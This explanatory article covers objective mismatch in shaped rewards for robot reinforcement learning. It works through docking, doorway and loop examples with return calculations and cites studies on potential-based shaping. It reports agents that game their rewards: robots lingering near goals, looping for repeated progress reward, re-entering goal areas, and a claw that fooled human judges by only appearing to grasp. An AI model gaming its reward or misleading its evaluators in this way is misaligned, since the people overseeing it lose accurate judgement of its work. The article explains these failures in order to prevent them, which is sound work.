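# Objective mismatch in shaped rewards for robot learning

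## Tasks, rewards and shaping in robot learning

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores each outcome with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase future reward. Roboticists use the method for driving, walking, grasping and other skills that are hard to write down as explicit rules. An untrained robot hardly ever finishes its task, so engineers usually supplement the reward for finishing with smaller rewards for partial progress, such as getting closer to the goal. This practice, called reward shaping, often determines whether the robot learns at all. However, the behaviour that collects the most shaped reward may not accomplish the task, a problem known as objective mismatch.

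### A robot, a room and a dock

One example of a task is for a wheeled robot in a corridor to drive into a room and stop at a charging dock, 8 metres away along the shortest clear path. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) introduces the basic vocabulary with a similar docking robot.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that bears on what happens next. In Lee's simple version it comes to two numbers, the robot's position relative to the dock and its velocity. An *action* is what the robot does at one step. Lee's robot picks an acceleration, but research on indoor navigation often uses a short menu, and the example here borrows one from Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*: go forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left, turn 10 degrees right, or stop. The *policy* is the rule, usually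 a neural network, that picks an action from what the robot observes. (A real robot never observes the full state. It has something like a depth camera and an estimate of how far it has moved.)

An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends when the robot chooses to stop, or after 500 actions if it never does. Yokoyama and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the robot stops within 0.2 metres of the goal, so a robot fails if it drives over the dock without stopping or stops in the doorway.

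The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 2.5 at the 41st step adds 2.5 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 1.67, to the return. The same bonus at the 400th step adds less than 0.05. The choice of γ changes which behaviour counts as best, so Lee treats it as part of the objective. The sums below use γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic readable.

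### Why a robot rarely finds a sparse reward

A *sparse reward* is given only when the robot completes the task, for example 2.5 for stopping at the dock and nothing otherwise. It describes the task well but makes learning difficult at the start of training, when the network picks among its four actions more or less at random.

To get within 0.2 metres of a dock 8 metres away, the robot needs at least 32 forward moves before its first stop. Turns don't affect that count, and "forward" and "stop" are equally likely, so the chance of making 32 forward moves before stopping is (1/2)³², or about one in 4.3 billion. This overestimates the chance of reaching the dock, because it includes attempts with enough forward moves in any direction. A random attempt lasts four actions on average, so fifty million steps of practice would allow about 12.5 million attempts, and the learning algorithm would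 almost certainly never receive the reward. Without it, the algorithm cannot distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained camera-guided agents in simulated buildings for 50 million steps. Agents trained with a shaped reward reached the goal in 79% of test episodes in buildings they had not seen, compared with 0.2% for agents rewarded only at the end. The agents rewarded only at the end had learned to choose "stop" as their first action, and trying fifteen training configurations did not fix this.

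Yokoyama and colleagues explain that if each step carries a small cost and the agent has not yet found the bonus, its best option is to end the episode at once. This explanation is incomplete, because the agent in Jain and colleagues' navigation experiment collapsed to the same behavior under a sparse reward with no step cost.

The rarity of sparse rewards doesn't fully explain why agents fail to learn from them. Jain and colleagues also trained agents in a simplified grid version of the same buildings, where the agent gets a clean overhead map instead of a camera image. These agents reached 94% success from the sparse reward alone. Agents can start learning by chance if some goals are close. For example, reaching a dock one metre straight ahead takes four forward moves and a stop, a sequence that random choice produces with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. Jain and colleagues hypothesise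 that the camera-guided agents fail because they have to learn to see and to plan at the same time. The comparison is imperfect because the grid agents trained until they had nearly stopped improving, but it does show that agents can sometimes learn from a sparse reward without shaping.

### The usual navigation reward

The standard remedy is to reward the robot at every step for the ground it has covered. In the version that Yokoyama and colleagues use, the reward at step *t* is

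$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.01,$$

with 2.5 added at the end if the robot has stopped at the goal. The quantity *d* is the length in metres of the shortest obstacle-free path from the robot to the goal. The decrease in distance is a *shaping term*, a reward whose purpose is to speed up learning, and the *shaped reward* is the whole sum, with the small cost per step and the success bonus included.

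Now the first forward move towards the dock earns 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 immediately, a turn on the spot costs 0.01, and a move in the wrong direction costs more. The robot gets useful feedback long before it has ever seen the dock. Over an episode of *T* steps the intermediate distances cancel, which leaves a return of

$$d_0 - d_T - 0.01\,T \quad (+\,2.5 \text{ on success}).$$

This cancelling is the idea behind potential-based shaping, a family of shaping terms built from differences between successive states.

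The training program needs a complete map of the building to calculate *d*. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) points out that the finished robot doesn't need the map, because it no longer receives a reward. That study used the same formula with a much smaller step cost of 0.0001, and found that its agent failed completely without the distance term.

Researchers still use this recipe, but they vary the numbers and add new terms. Jain and colleagues set the success bonus at 10. *Think before Go* (2026), in which the robot must find where someone took a photograph, also rewards turning towards the right view once the robot is close. *GLST* (2026), on robots that visit a series of goals, adds rewards for exploration and a stable gait to those for progress and completion, and penalises collisions and rolling too far to one side.

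### When the reward and the task disagree

Whether any of this has worked is a matter for the *task measure*, the test by which people judge whether the robot did the job. It has to stay separate from the training reward. For the docking robot, the measure is whether it stopped within 0.2 metres of the dock. Here are three runs that the robot might produce, scored with Yokoyama and colleagues' formula:

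| Run | What happens | Distance gained | Step cost | Bonus | Shaped reward | Docked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops one forward move short, after 40 steps | 7.75 | −0.40 | 0 | 7.35 | No |
| B | Wanders, then stops at the dock after 400 steps | 8.00 | −4.00 | 2.50 | 6.50 | Yes |
| C | Drives directly to the dock and stops, after 41 steps | 8.00 | −0.41 | 2.50 | 10.09 | Yes |

Run A earns more shaped reward than run B but does worse on the task measure. This is the simplest case of objective mismatch. It extends from runs to policies, because a policy that always produced runs like A would earn more shaped reward than one that always produced runs like B, but would do worse at the task.

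Run C is in the table to show that a disagreement somewhere in the ranking does not necessarily prevent the robot from learning the task. C beats A and B on both counts, so a learning algorithm that finds C does not have to choose between them. The mismatch does harm when the run with the highest shaped reward is a failure, or when learning stalls among runs that the reward puts in the wrong order. Nearly any practical reward will misorder some pair of runs, so judging a reward also requires asking whether training is likely to end at the worse run of such a pair.

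*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes the same comparison formally, between a true reward and a simpler proxy for it. One of its examples is a household robot that cleans rooms. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, while the robot's reward is 1 for any room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns the robot more (2) than cleaning only the kitchen (1), but the owner values the clean kitchen (3) more than the other two rooms together (2.5). If the kitchen is worth only 2, the two rewards rank this pair of options the same way. The proxy is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the simplification is safe. A mismatch like this may lead to *reward hacking*, in which the robot earns a high reward through behaviour that does not accomplish what the designer intended.

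The definition depends heavily on the task measure, which people can also dispute. Yokoyama and colleagues tested two policies on a real robot in an apartment, six runs each. One policy could steer while moving, and the other had to stop to turn. The steering policy took 48 seconds on average, compared with 74 for the halting policy, but its path was slightly longer (6.95 metres against 6.81). A standard score based on path length favoured the halting policy, 91 to 89. The score that Yokoyama and colleagues propose, based on completion time, favoured the steering policy, 57 to 37. Someone has to decide whether distance or time matters before it makes sense to claim that a reward has taught the robot the wrong behaviour.

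Two stock examples of mismatch are hypothetical. In one, a mobile robot earns reward at every step for being near its goal and waits at the doorway instead of going in. In the other, a gripper earns reward for contact force and crushes the object it should lift. Behaviour similar to the first example has been reported. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes a simulated navigation agent that kept crossing in and out of the goal area to collect a reward for turning towards the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent whose job was to provoke collisions with a mobile robot lingered in the robot's laser-scanner zone, where it accumulated reward without any collision. There seems to be no reported case like the gripper example. *Just Add Force for Contact-Rich Robot Policies* (2024) reports a gripper that occasionally crushed soft objects abruptly, but its policy had learned from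 demonstrations rather than from a reward for force.

The phrase "objective mismatch" also names a different problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where a robot plans with a learned model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate model does not necessarily give better control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies.

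### Failures with other causes

A robot can fail after training for reasons other than a bad reward. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. Its estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp unsuitable, or the motion too late, and the miss alone does not show which. Similarly, a robot's failure to reach its dock does not by itself show the cause. Three other faults are easy to confuse with objective mismatch.

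**Learning that has not converged.** The agent that pressed "stop" at once in Jain and colleagues' experiment earned almost nothing, although reaching the goal would have earned up to 10. The reward favored success, but the algorithm had not learned to achieve it. One way to check for this is to drive the robot to the dock by hand, score that run with the training reward, and compare the score with what the policy earns. If the hand-driven run scores higher, the reward at least ranks those two runs correctly, and it makes sense to examine the learning first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists typical causes of learning failures for one common algorithm. For instance, a policy that improves and then collapses often points to overestimates of future reward or to stale training data. A higher score for the good run does not rule out a problem with the reward, however. A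 policy stuck on run A earns 2.74 less than run C, so it has not converged, but the generous reward for a near miss may be part of why it got stuck.

Some simulators let a robot that hits a wall slide along it. Yokoyama and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that agents trained with this setting often exploit it to reach the goal, and that they collide much more often on a real robot. In the simulator, both the reward and the task measure record that the robot arrived. The error is in the physics, so a better reward for progress would not fix it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also separate flawed objectives from exploitable environments in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such cases, but their own cases show that the distinction is not sharp. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared,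 and averaged 20% more points than human players without finishing the course. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flawed objective, but they also remark that it would probably not have happened with a slightly different layout of targets.

A reward can be wrong because of a false sensor reading, even when the reward rule is sound. If the dock's contact switch sticks, the training program records a success and gives the 2.5 bonus for docking while the robot stands in the corridor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how many messes it sees, through cameras that show only part of the office. Human observers can also be misled. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment in which people judged a simulated claw's attempts to grasp an object, which they saw on a screen from a single angle. The claw learned to hover between the camera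 and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, without changing what they were asking for. Such faults are hard to notice because the task measure often relies on the same camera or switch as the reward, and an automatic success detector can be wrong in the same way. The reward and the task measure then agree, and finding the error takes an independent look at the robot.

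## Rewards for being near the goal, and the robot that waits at the doorway

In the docking example, the distance term of the navigation reward rewards the robot for getting closer to the dock, so a robot that stands still earns nothing from that term. A simpler design rewards the robot for being close. This gives the learning algorithm a signal at every step near the goal, but the robot keeps earning reward for as long as it stays there. If reaching the goal ends the episode and stops this reward, the robot may earn more by not finishing.

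### The doorway calculation

Suppose the docking robot has got as far as the doorway. It earns *b* = 0.2 for each step it spends there and 10 for reaching the dock, which ends the episode. The dock is 20 steps further on, the steps in between pay nothing, and γ = 0.99. A robot that waits in the doorway forever has a return of

$$0.2 + 0.2\,\gamma + 0.2\,\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.99} = 20.$$

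A robot that leaves immediately gets 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. The best policy under this reward function is to wait, even though the bonus is fifty times the reward for a single step.

To see where the answer changes, consider putting off the departure by one step. The robot gains *b*, but the 8.2 comes one step later and so shrinks by 1%, or about 0.08. If *b* is above 0.08, it pays to wait one more step. The robot then faces exactly the same choice again, so it never leaves. For a bonus *B* that is *n* steps away, waiting wins whenever

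$$b > (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{n} B.$$

With *b* = 0.2, no discount factor gets this robot through the door. At γ = 0.999, waiting is worth 200 and leaving is worth 9.8. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth only 2, but discounting reduces the distant bonus to 1.2. The right-hand side of the inequality peaks at about 0.18, near γ = 0.95, so it is always less than *b*.

### Time limits, bonuses and one-off payments

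Other changes do make a difference. The table compares a robot that waits until the end of the episode with one that leaves at once.

| Version of the example | Wait to the end | Leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 8.2 |
| Payment of 0.05 per step | 5 | 8.2 |
| Bonus of 30 | 20 | 24.5 |
| 50 steps left before a time limit | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 100 steps left before a time limit | 12.7 | 8.2 |
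| Payment of 0.2 once, on entry | 0.2 | 8.4 |

A time limit caps what the robot can earn by waiting, and with 52 steps or fewer left it does better to leave at once than to wait until time runs out. But it can also wait until there is just enough time to reach the dock. With 100 steps left, waiting for 79 steps and then going to the dock is worth 14.7, more than either option in the table. That robot would pass the task measure, but it would take almost five times as long as necessary. It would also need some way to track the time left, which a policy that receives only the robot's position lacks. Some training programs treat the time limit as an interruption and credit the robot with an estimate of what it would have earned afterwards, so the limit does little to discourage waiting.

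With the original reward for nearness, the bonus for reaching the goal has to exceed about 24.5 before leaving the doorway is worth more than waiting there. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), which trains navigation models by reinforcement learning, leaves a much wider margin. Its reward for nearness is at most 1 per step, and the robot gets 2,000 for arriving, which ends the episode. If γ is 0.99 and we ignore the smaller terms, endless waiting is worth at most 100, so continuing to the goal is worth more from anywhere within almost 300 steps of it. The margin shrinks as γ rises, and at 0.9995 waiting could be worth up to 2,000, as much as the reward for arriving. A larger bonus also makes no difference to learning until the robot has reached the goal at least once.

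Giving the reward only once is the more dependable change, because the robot then gains nothing by staying. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) places checkpoints along a planned route and rewards the robot only the first time it reaches each one. *Passing Through Narrow Gaps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with 98 doorways. It rewards progress towards a marker at the entrance, and when the robot comes within 0.5 metres, the target switches to a marker on the far side. This was meant to make the robot approach at the right angle, but the switch also puts any further reward for progress beyond the doorway.

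In manipulation tasks, the same conflict can arise between consecutive stages. A robot rewarded for holding an object loses that reward when it puts the object down. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) avoids this by giving the robot the full reward for approaching, grasping and lifting once the object is within 0.3 metres of its destination, whatever the robot's hands are doing.

A reward for nearness can also bring a robot too close. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) rewards a mobile robot with an arm for bringing its base near the target, but the reward stops increasing within a set radius. According to the paper, the robot would otherwise drive its base onto the target, where the arm could no longer reach comfortably. The design also multiplies this reward by one for the arm's pose, so a robot that parks nearby with its arm in the wrong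 position receives little reward.

### A collision test that rewarded near misses

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, mentioned earlier for its lingering agent, documents a case in which rewards for nearness competed with the intended outcome. The agent controlled a simulated human on a factory floor, choosing its walking speed, up to 1.5 metres per second, and its turning rate. It succeeded if it caused a collision that exposed a flaw in a mobile robot's controller. The robot predicted the human's movements and steered to avoid a collision. In two of the three set-ups, it also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop when something came too close.

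The agent's reward was based on a measure of risk. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds of both parties. If the robot was moving without contact, the score was *e*⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the distance between them, presumably in metres. A stationary robot scored zero. In the original version of the reward, the agent received this score at every step.

The agent learned to walk in front of the robot and set off the emergency stop. Because a stationary robot gave no reward, the agent then stepped out of the scanner's range so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. At half a metre from a moving robot, the agent received 0.61 per step, so about 165 such steps would match the lowest score for a collision, ignoring discounting. Attempts lasted up to 30 seconds, so if the simulator ran at more than five or six steps per second, repeated near misses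 could score higher than the collision the researchers wanted.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* first added a rule that ended an attempt if the agent stayed in the scanner's range too long without a collision. This reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. The paper then gave no reward until the last step, when the agent received the highest risk score of the attempt. Under this rule, near misses earn at most 1 in total, however often the agent repeats them. The paper reports no reward hacking in the runs that used this rule.

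The comparison covered three starting positions, three scanner settings (none, 1.25 metres and 2 metres) and three methods: accumulated reward, maximum reward and random sampling. That makes 27 configurations, and with three runs of each there were 81 runs, each limited to 20,000 attempts. These are the average computation times for the two rewards, in hours and minutes:

| Start | Scanner range | Accumulated reward | Maximum reward |
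|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | None | 47:47 | 33:49 |
| Crossing | 1.25 m | 42:13 | 34:23 |
| Crossing | 2 m | 47:50 | 25:34 |
| Overtaking | None | 52:51 | 37:24 |
| Overtaking | 1.25 m | 77:45 | 34:57 |
| Overtaking | 2 m | 50:16 | 19:41 |
| Head-on | None | 64:43 | 52:40 |
| Head-on | 1.25 m | 77:03 | 42:47 |
| Head-on | 2 m | 48:44 | 28:28 |

The average time over the nine rows fell from about 57 hours to 34. The researchers take this as confirmation that the hacking had stopped. The evidence is indirect, because the time also fell by 19 to 29% in the set-ups without a scanner, where the agent could not have used the emergency stop in this way. The collision counts are more relevant. The maximum reward produced more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the accumulated reward did so in 19. The variety of collisions hardly differed between the two rewards.

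The researchers tested only one robot system and do not claim that the result generalizes. Rewarding the maximum score suits a test where only the single most dangerous moment matters. It would also suit the docking robot, since waiting in the doorway would not raise its highest score so far. It would not suit a task like carrying a tray, where the robot has to do well at every step.

### Treating a means as an end

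The doorway is useful only for reaching the dock, but the reward function gives the robot credit for being there as though that were valuable in itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study how much of this confusion between means and ends it takes to make a policy perform very badly.

Their example has three states. In the *common state*, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on reaches the *instrumental goal* with a small probability ε at each step. There, the reward is −1, and the agent can stay or move on. Moving on takes the agent to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward *M* and returns it to the common state. There are no episodes and no discounting. The agent's performance is its long-run average reward per step.

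With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the designer's reward gives 5 at the instrumental goal instead of the true −1, the full cycle earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy under the designer's reward is therefore to stay, which lowers the true average from 0.97 to −1.

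Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a mixture of reward and value. The *value* of a state, *V*\*, measures how promising it is. It is the expected sum of all rewards from that state onwards, each minus the long-run average, if the agent follows the best policy. A designer's reward r̂ *conflates* the true reward *r* with value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive *c*, some constant *k* and some β between 0 and 1, with 0 excluded. The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants *c* and *k* are there because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, does not change which policy has the highest long-run average. (This is not true of the doorway example. There the robot can end the episode, so an extra payment at every step would be a reason to prolong it.)

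In the numerical example, if we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99. These values are close because the goals are one step apart, even though their true rewards are −1 and 100. Mixing a little value into the reward therefore greatly raises the reward at the instrumental goal, and staying there becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 2%. For *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, a case that Marklund and colleagues illustrate, the threshold is about 13%.

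Their Theorem 1 generalises this within the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation β\*, however small, every policy that maximises the designer's reward has a true average of −1 if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β\*/3 and *M* > 9/β\*². For a conflation of 5%, that means an ε below about 0.017 and an *M* above 3,600. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since waiting already maximises the designer's reward at 5% with *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01. The theorem covers only sufficiently extreme versions of this example, so it does not imply that a slight conflation is harmful in every environment.

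Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

The doorway example has both. The robot can dock only once per episode, but it can stay in the doorway, close to the dock, indefinitely. Even if the robot returned to the corridor and kept working after each docking, waiting at 0.2 per step would earn a higher average reward per step than docking whenever a full round took more than about 50 steps.

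The paper's theorem covers only the three-state example, and a more general result is left to future work. The paper also notes that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. It concentrates on rewards learned from human choices, although it says hand-written shaping may often cause the same problem. Its closest real case comes from a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to fetch a key. None of the paper's examples involves a physical robot.

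### Stuck behind a wall

In all the calculations so far, the robot waits because waiting earns more reward. A robot can also stop short of the goal when continuing would earn more, because every small change in its behaviour lowers the reward. This often happens when the reward uses straight-line distance and an obstacle is in the way.

Suppose the docking robot starts 8 metres from the dock in a straight line, and a wall crosses that line 2 metres before the dock. The only door is off to one side, 5 metres from the dock. If the usual navigation reward is changed to use straight-line distance instead of path length and to drop step costs, a robot that stops at the wall earns 6. A robot that backs away and stops at the door earns 3, and one that goes through the door and docks earns 8 + 2.5 = 10.5. Docking is the best policy, but an algorithm that improves the policy a little at a time has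 to get past behaviour that earns less than stopping at the wall.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in simulated mazes in *Keeping Your Distance*. Their basic reward was 1 for ending at the goal and otherwise minus the final distance from it, so failure always earned less than success. In a flat maze, a standard learning algorithm with this reward settled into a corridor at the top and never reached the goal in five runs. In a U-shaped maze, a four-legged robot got stuck because of the wall. When a curiosity reward replaced the distance reward, the agent reached the goal in one of five runs in the flat maze and two of five in the U-shaped one.

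Trott and colleagues proposed a remedy called Sibling Rivalry, in which the policy makes two attempts at the same goal from the same starting point. Each attempt earns more reward for ending farther from where the other ended. The algorithm leaves a failed attempt out of training if it ended closer to the goal than the other, unless the two ended within a set distance of each other. These rules push the policy away from the places where it tends to stop. With this method, the agent found the goal in all five runs in both mazes. As the U-shaped mazes got longer, however, success began to depend on choosing the set distance carefully. The method also needs control over the starting point, which is easy in a simulator but takes more work with a physical robot.

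This can also happen without a wall. In another of Trott and colleagues' tasks, the agent moved around a grid of 13 by 13 pixels and switched them on or off to reproduce a picture. It could reach the goal without ever moving away from it. But early in training its choices were close to random, and switching a pixel on usually made the match worse, so the agent quickly learned not to switch any pixels.

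Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) still encountered this problem in *Into My Arms*, where they trained a simulated humanoid robot to lift a large ball from a table and put it in a raised box more than 2.5 metres away. When the reward was based on the ball's distance from its destination, the robot learned to lift and carry the ball but could not get it past the side of the box, because the fastest way to gain reward led straight into it. The robot succeeded when the researchers rewarded it for moving the ball along ten waypoints that went up and over the side.

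The waypoints were only a rough guide, with a tolerance of half a metre. In a related task, moving a model of a person from a bed to a wheelchair, the policy followed the whole suggested path after about 5 million steps of training. Later it gradually departed from the path and still succeeded. Miller and colleagues had added other terms to the reward before they tested the waypoints, so the result shows what the path contributed beyond those terms.

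Rewarding only new progress does not solve this problem, although it stops a robot from collecting rewards by standing still. *GLST*, whose method rewards a robot each time it gets closer to its goal than before, acknowledges that this also rewards progress into a dead end. The robot may collect those rewards first, even when it can already see that the direction is bad.

### Finding out why a robot waits

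A robot that waits because waiting scores higher can look the same as one that is stuck. To help tell them apart, a person can drive the robot to the dock by hand and score that run with the training reward. In the doorway example, the hand-driven run scores 8.2 and waiting scores 20, so the reward needs to change. A better learning algorithm would only find the waiting policy sooner. At the wall, the hand-driven run scores 10.5 and stopping scores 6, so more exploration or a reward based on path length could be enough.

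Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Sight Over Site*, report a case that at first looks like the doorway one. Their simulated robot had to find a position from which it could see a target. During training, it often turned back and forth on the spot until it reached the 100-step limit. The robot received a reward of up to 0.2 per step for facing the target and 10 for success, and Kuhlmann and colleagues explain that it was exploiting the reward for facing the target.

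The full reward, however, suggests a different diagnosis. It also subtracted 0.05 per step and 10 for running out of time. Without discounting, a robot that stood still and faced the target perfectly would earn at most 99 × 0.15 − 10, or 4.85. An average direct run covered 2.1 metres and earned about 5 for progress plus 10 for success, minus some small deductions. If these values already applied when the robot was turning on the spot, driving to the target would have earned more, and the robot was stuck in a worse behaviour. The reward for facing the target may well have helped to keep it there, as may the penalty of 10 for a collision, because moving is risky for a robot that still steers badly.

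Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 per step for staying within about 9 centimetres of the same spot for more than three steps. Standing still then lost at least 0.35 per step. They found it particularly useful for getting the agent out of places where it had stopped making progress. Such a penalty works in both situations, so they did not need to establish which one they had.

With physical robots the cause can be harder to pin down. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting parts, using a neural network that scores progress Φ from 0 to 1. The obvious reward is the change in this score from one step to the next. Without discounting, standing still would earn nothing. With discounting, the return works out as

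$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The last term has the same form as the doorway reward, in effect giving the robot (1 − γ)Φ for each step it spends at a given level of progress. Tan and colleagues conclude that this reward encourages a robot to stay in a high-scoring state instead of finishing.

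However, a finished task has the highest score, so a robot that can finish reliably and without going backwards still scores higher by finishing than by waiting at 0.8. Waiting can be better when the last step is risky, as Tan and colleagues also mention. For example, suppose a robot at 0.8 gains 0.2 if it inserts the part but loses 0.5 if the part slips, and has no time for another attempt. It should try only if it expects to succeed more than 71% of the time.

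In tests on three physical tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with potential-based shaping and 41.3% without it. Potential-based shaping slightly penalizes the robot for each step it stands still at a positive score. Without it, Tan and colleagues report, the robot reached "good-enough" states and stagnated. The results don't show whether waiting was the best policy under the simpler reward or whether the robot had just stopped learning there.

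## Rewards for progress that are never taken back, and robots that move in loops

A navigation reward usually goes up when the robot moves closer to the dock and down by the same amount when it moves away. Some reward functions leave out the decrease, often because the designer does not want to penalise a robot for backing away from an obstacle. With this one-sided progress reward, the robot can repeatedly back away and earn reward for covering the same metre again.

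### What a loop is worth

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal and moves one metre per step, forwards or backwards. It earns 1 for a metre forward and nothing for a metre back, and every step costs 0.1. Reaching the goal earns 20 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, driving straight to the goal has a return of

$$0.9\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9) + 20\,\gamma^9 \approx 8.6 + 18.3 = 26.9.$$

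A robot that steps forward and back forever earns 0.9 and −0.1 in turn, which comes to

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.1\,\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2} \approx 40.3.$$

So the loop is worth more, although the robot never gets more than a metre closer. Driving nine metres and then looping just in front of the goal is worth even more, at 44.1. From that position, looping is worth 39.7 and finishing is worth 0.9 plus the bonus, so the best policy reaches the goal only if the bonus is above about 39. At γ = 0.999 the bonus must be above about 399, and at γ = 0.9 a bonus of 3 is enough. Without discounting or a time limit, no bonus is large enough, because the robot loses nothing by collecting it later.

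As in the doorway example, a time limit only encourages the robot to use up its spare time first, because each round of the loop adds 0.80, while delaying the 26.9 by two steps reduces its discounted value by only 0.53. The penalty for staying in one place that Kuhlmann and colleagues used would not help here, because this robot is always moving. A higher step cost would work. Ignoring discounting, it would have to be above 0.5, so that the penalty for two steps exceeds the reward for moving one metre forward. But, as explained earlier, a step cost can teach an untrained robot to stop at once.

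It is simpler to change the progress reward itself. The table compares the one-sided version with two alternatives.

| The robot earns 1 for | Loop forever | Drive to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Each metre forward | 40.3 | 26.9 |
| Each metre forward, and loses 1 for each metre back | −9.5 | 26.9 |
| Each metre closer than it has ever been | −9.0 | 26.9 |

The step cost totals −10 over an endless episode. In the second row, the robot gains 0.5 from the loop because of discounting: each metre forward comes one step before the metre back that would otherwise cancel it. In the third row, the robot earns 1 for its first step and nothing after that.

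### The bicycle and the ball

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, an agent trained to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

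A bicycle cannot easily reverse, so it loops by riding in a circle. Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, and the goal lies outside the circle. On each lap of a circle of radius *R*, the bicycle gets 2*R* closer to the goal and then 2*R* farther away. It is rewarded for 2*R* metres of progress for every 2π*R* metres it rides, or about 0.32 per metre, whatever the radius. Riding straight at the goal earns about three times as much per metre, but only until the bicycle arrives. If the goal was far away, circling may not have been the best policy even under this reward. The agent may have settled into it because it had learned to balance in a turn but not yet to hold a course. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal.

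*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), reduces the bicycle example to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for the other moves towards the goal. Moving forward and back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, and since there is no discounting, every extra round trip increases the total. To fix this, the designer gives the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in value to the reward for each move. Moving forward still adds 3, but moving back subtracts 3, so the round trip totals −2, as it did without shaping.

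*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which Klassen's slides present, traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. It also describes a soccer-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball, since possession is important in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This reward doesn't depend on distance, but it has the same fault. The robot lost no reward when it broke contact with the ball, so it could earn the reward again a moment later.

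### A navigation agent that kept re-entering the goal area

In both of these cases the one-sided reward is easy to see. It was harder to spot in a reward for image navigation, the task in which a robot has to find the place where someone took a photograph. Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022), in *Zero Experience Required*, wanted their simulated agent to connect the photograph with what it sees at the goal. With the usual reward, an agent looking for an oven could stop beside it while facing a book on the counter and still receive the full bonus. They therefore added a second shaping term, which applies only within 1 metre of the goal:

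$$[d_t \le 1]\,(\alpha_{t-1} - \alpha_t).$$

Here α is the angle in radians between the agent's current view and the view in the photograph, and the bracket equals 1 inside the goal area and 0 outside it. The agent also earned 5 for stopping in the goal area and another 5 if it was facing within 25 degrees of the correct direction.

Inside the goal area, this term gives the agent reward for turning towards the view and takes it back for turning away. But the agent can leave the area, turn away where turning doesn't affect the reward, and come back in to earn the reward again. The agent in the 2023 study *OVRL-V2* did this repeatedly and never ended the episode.

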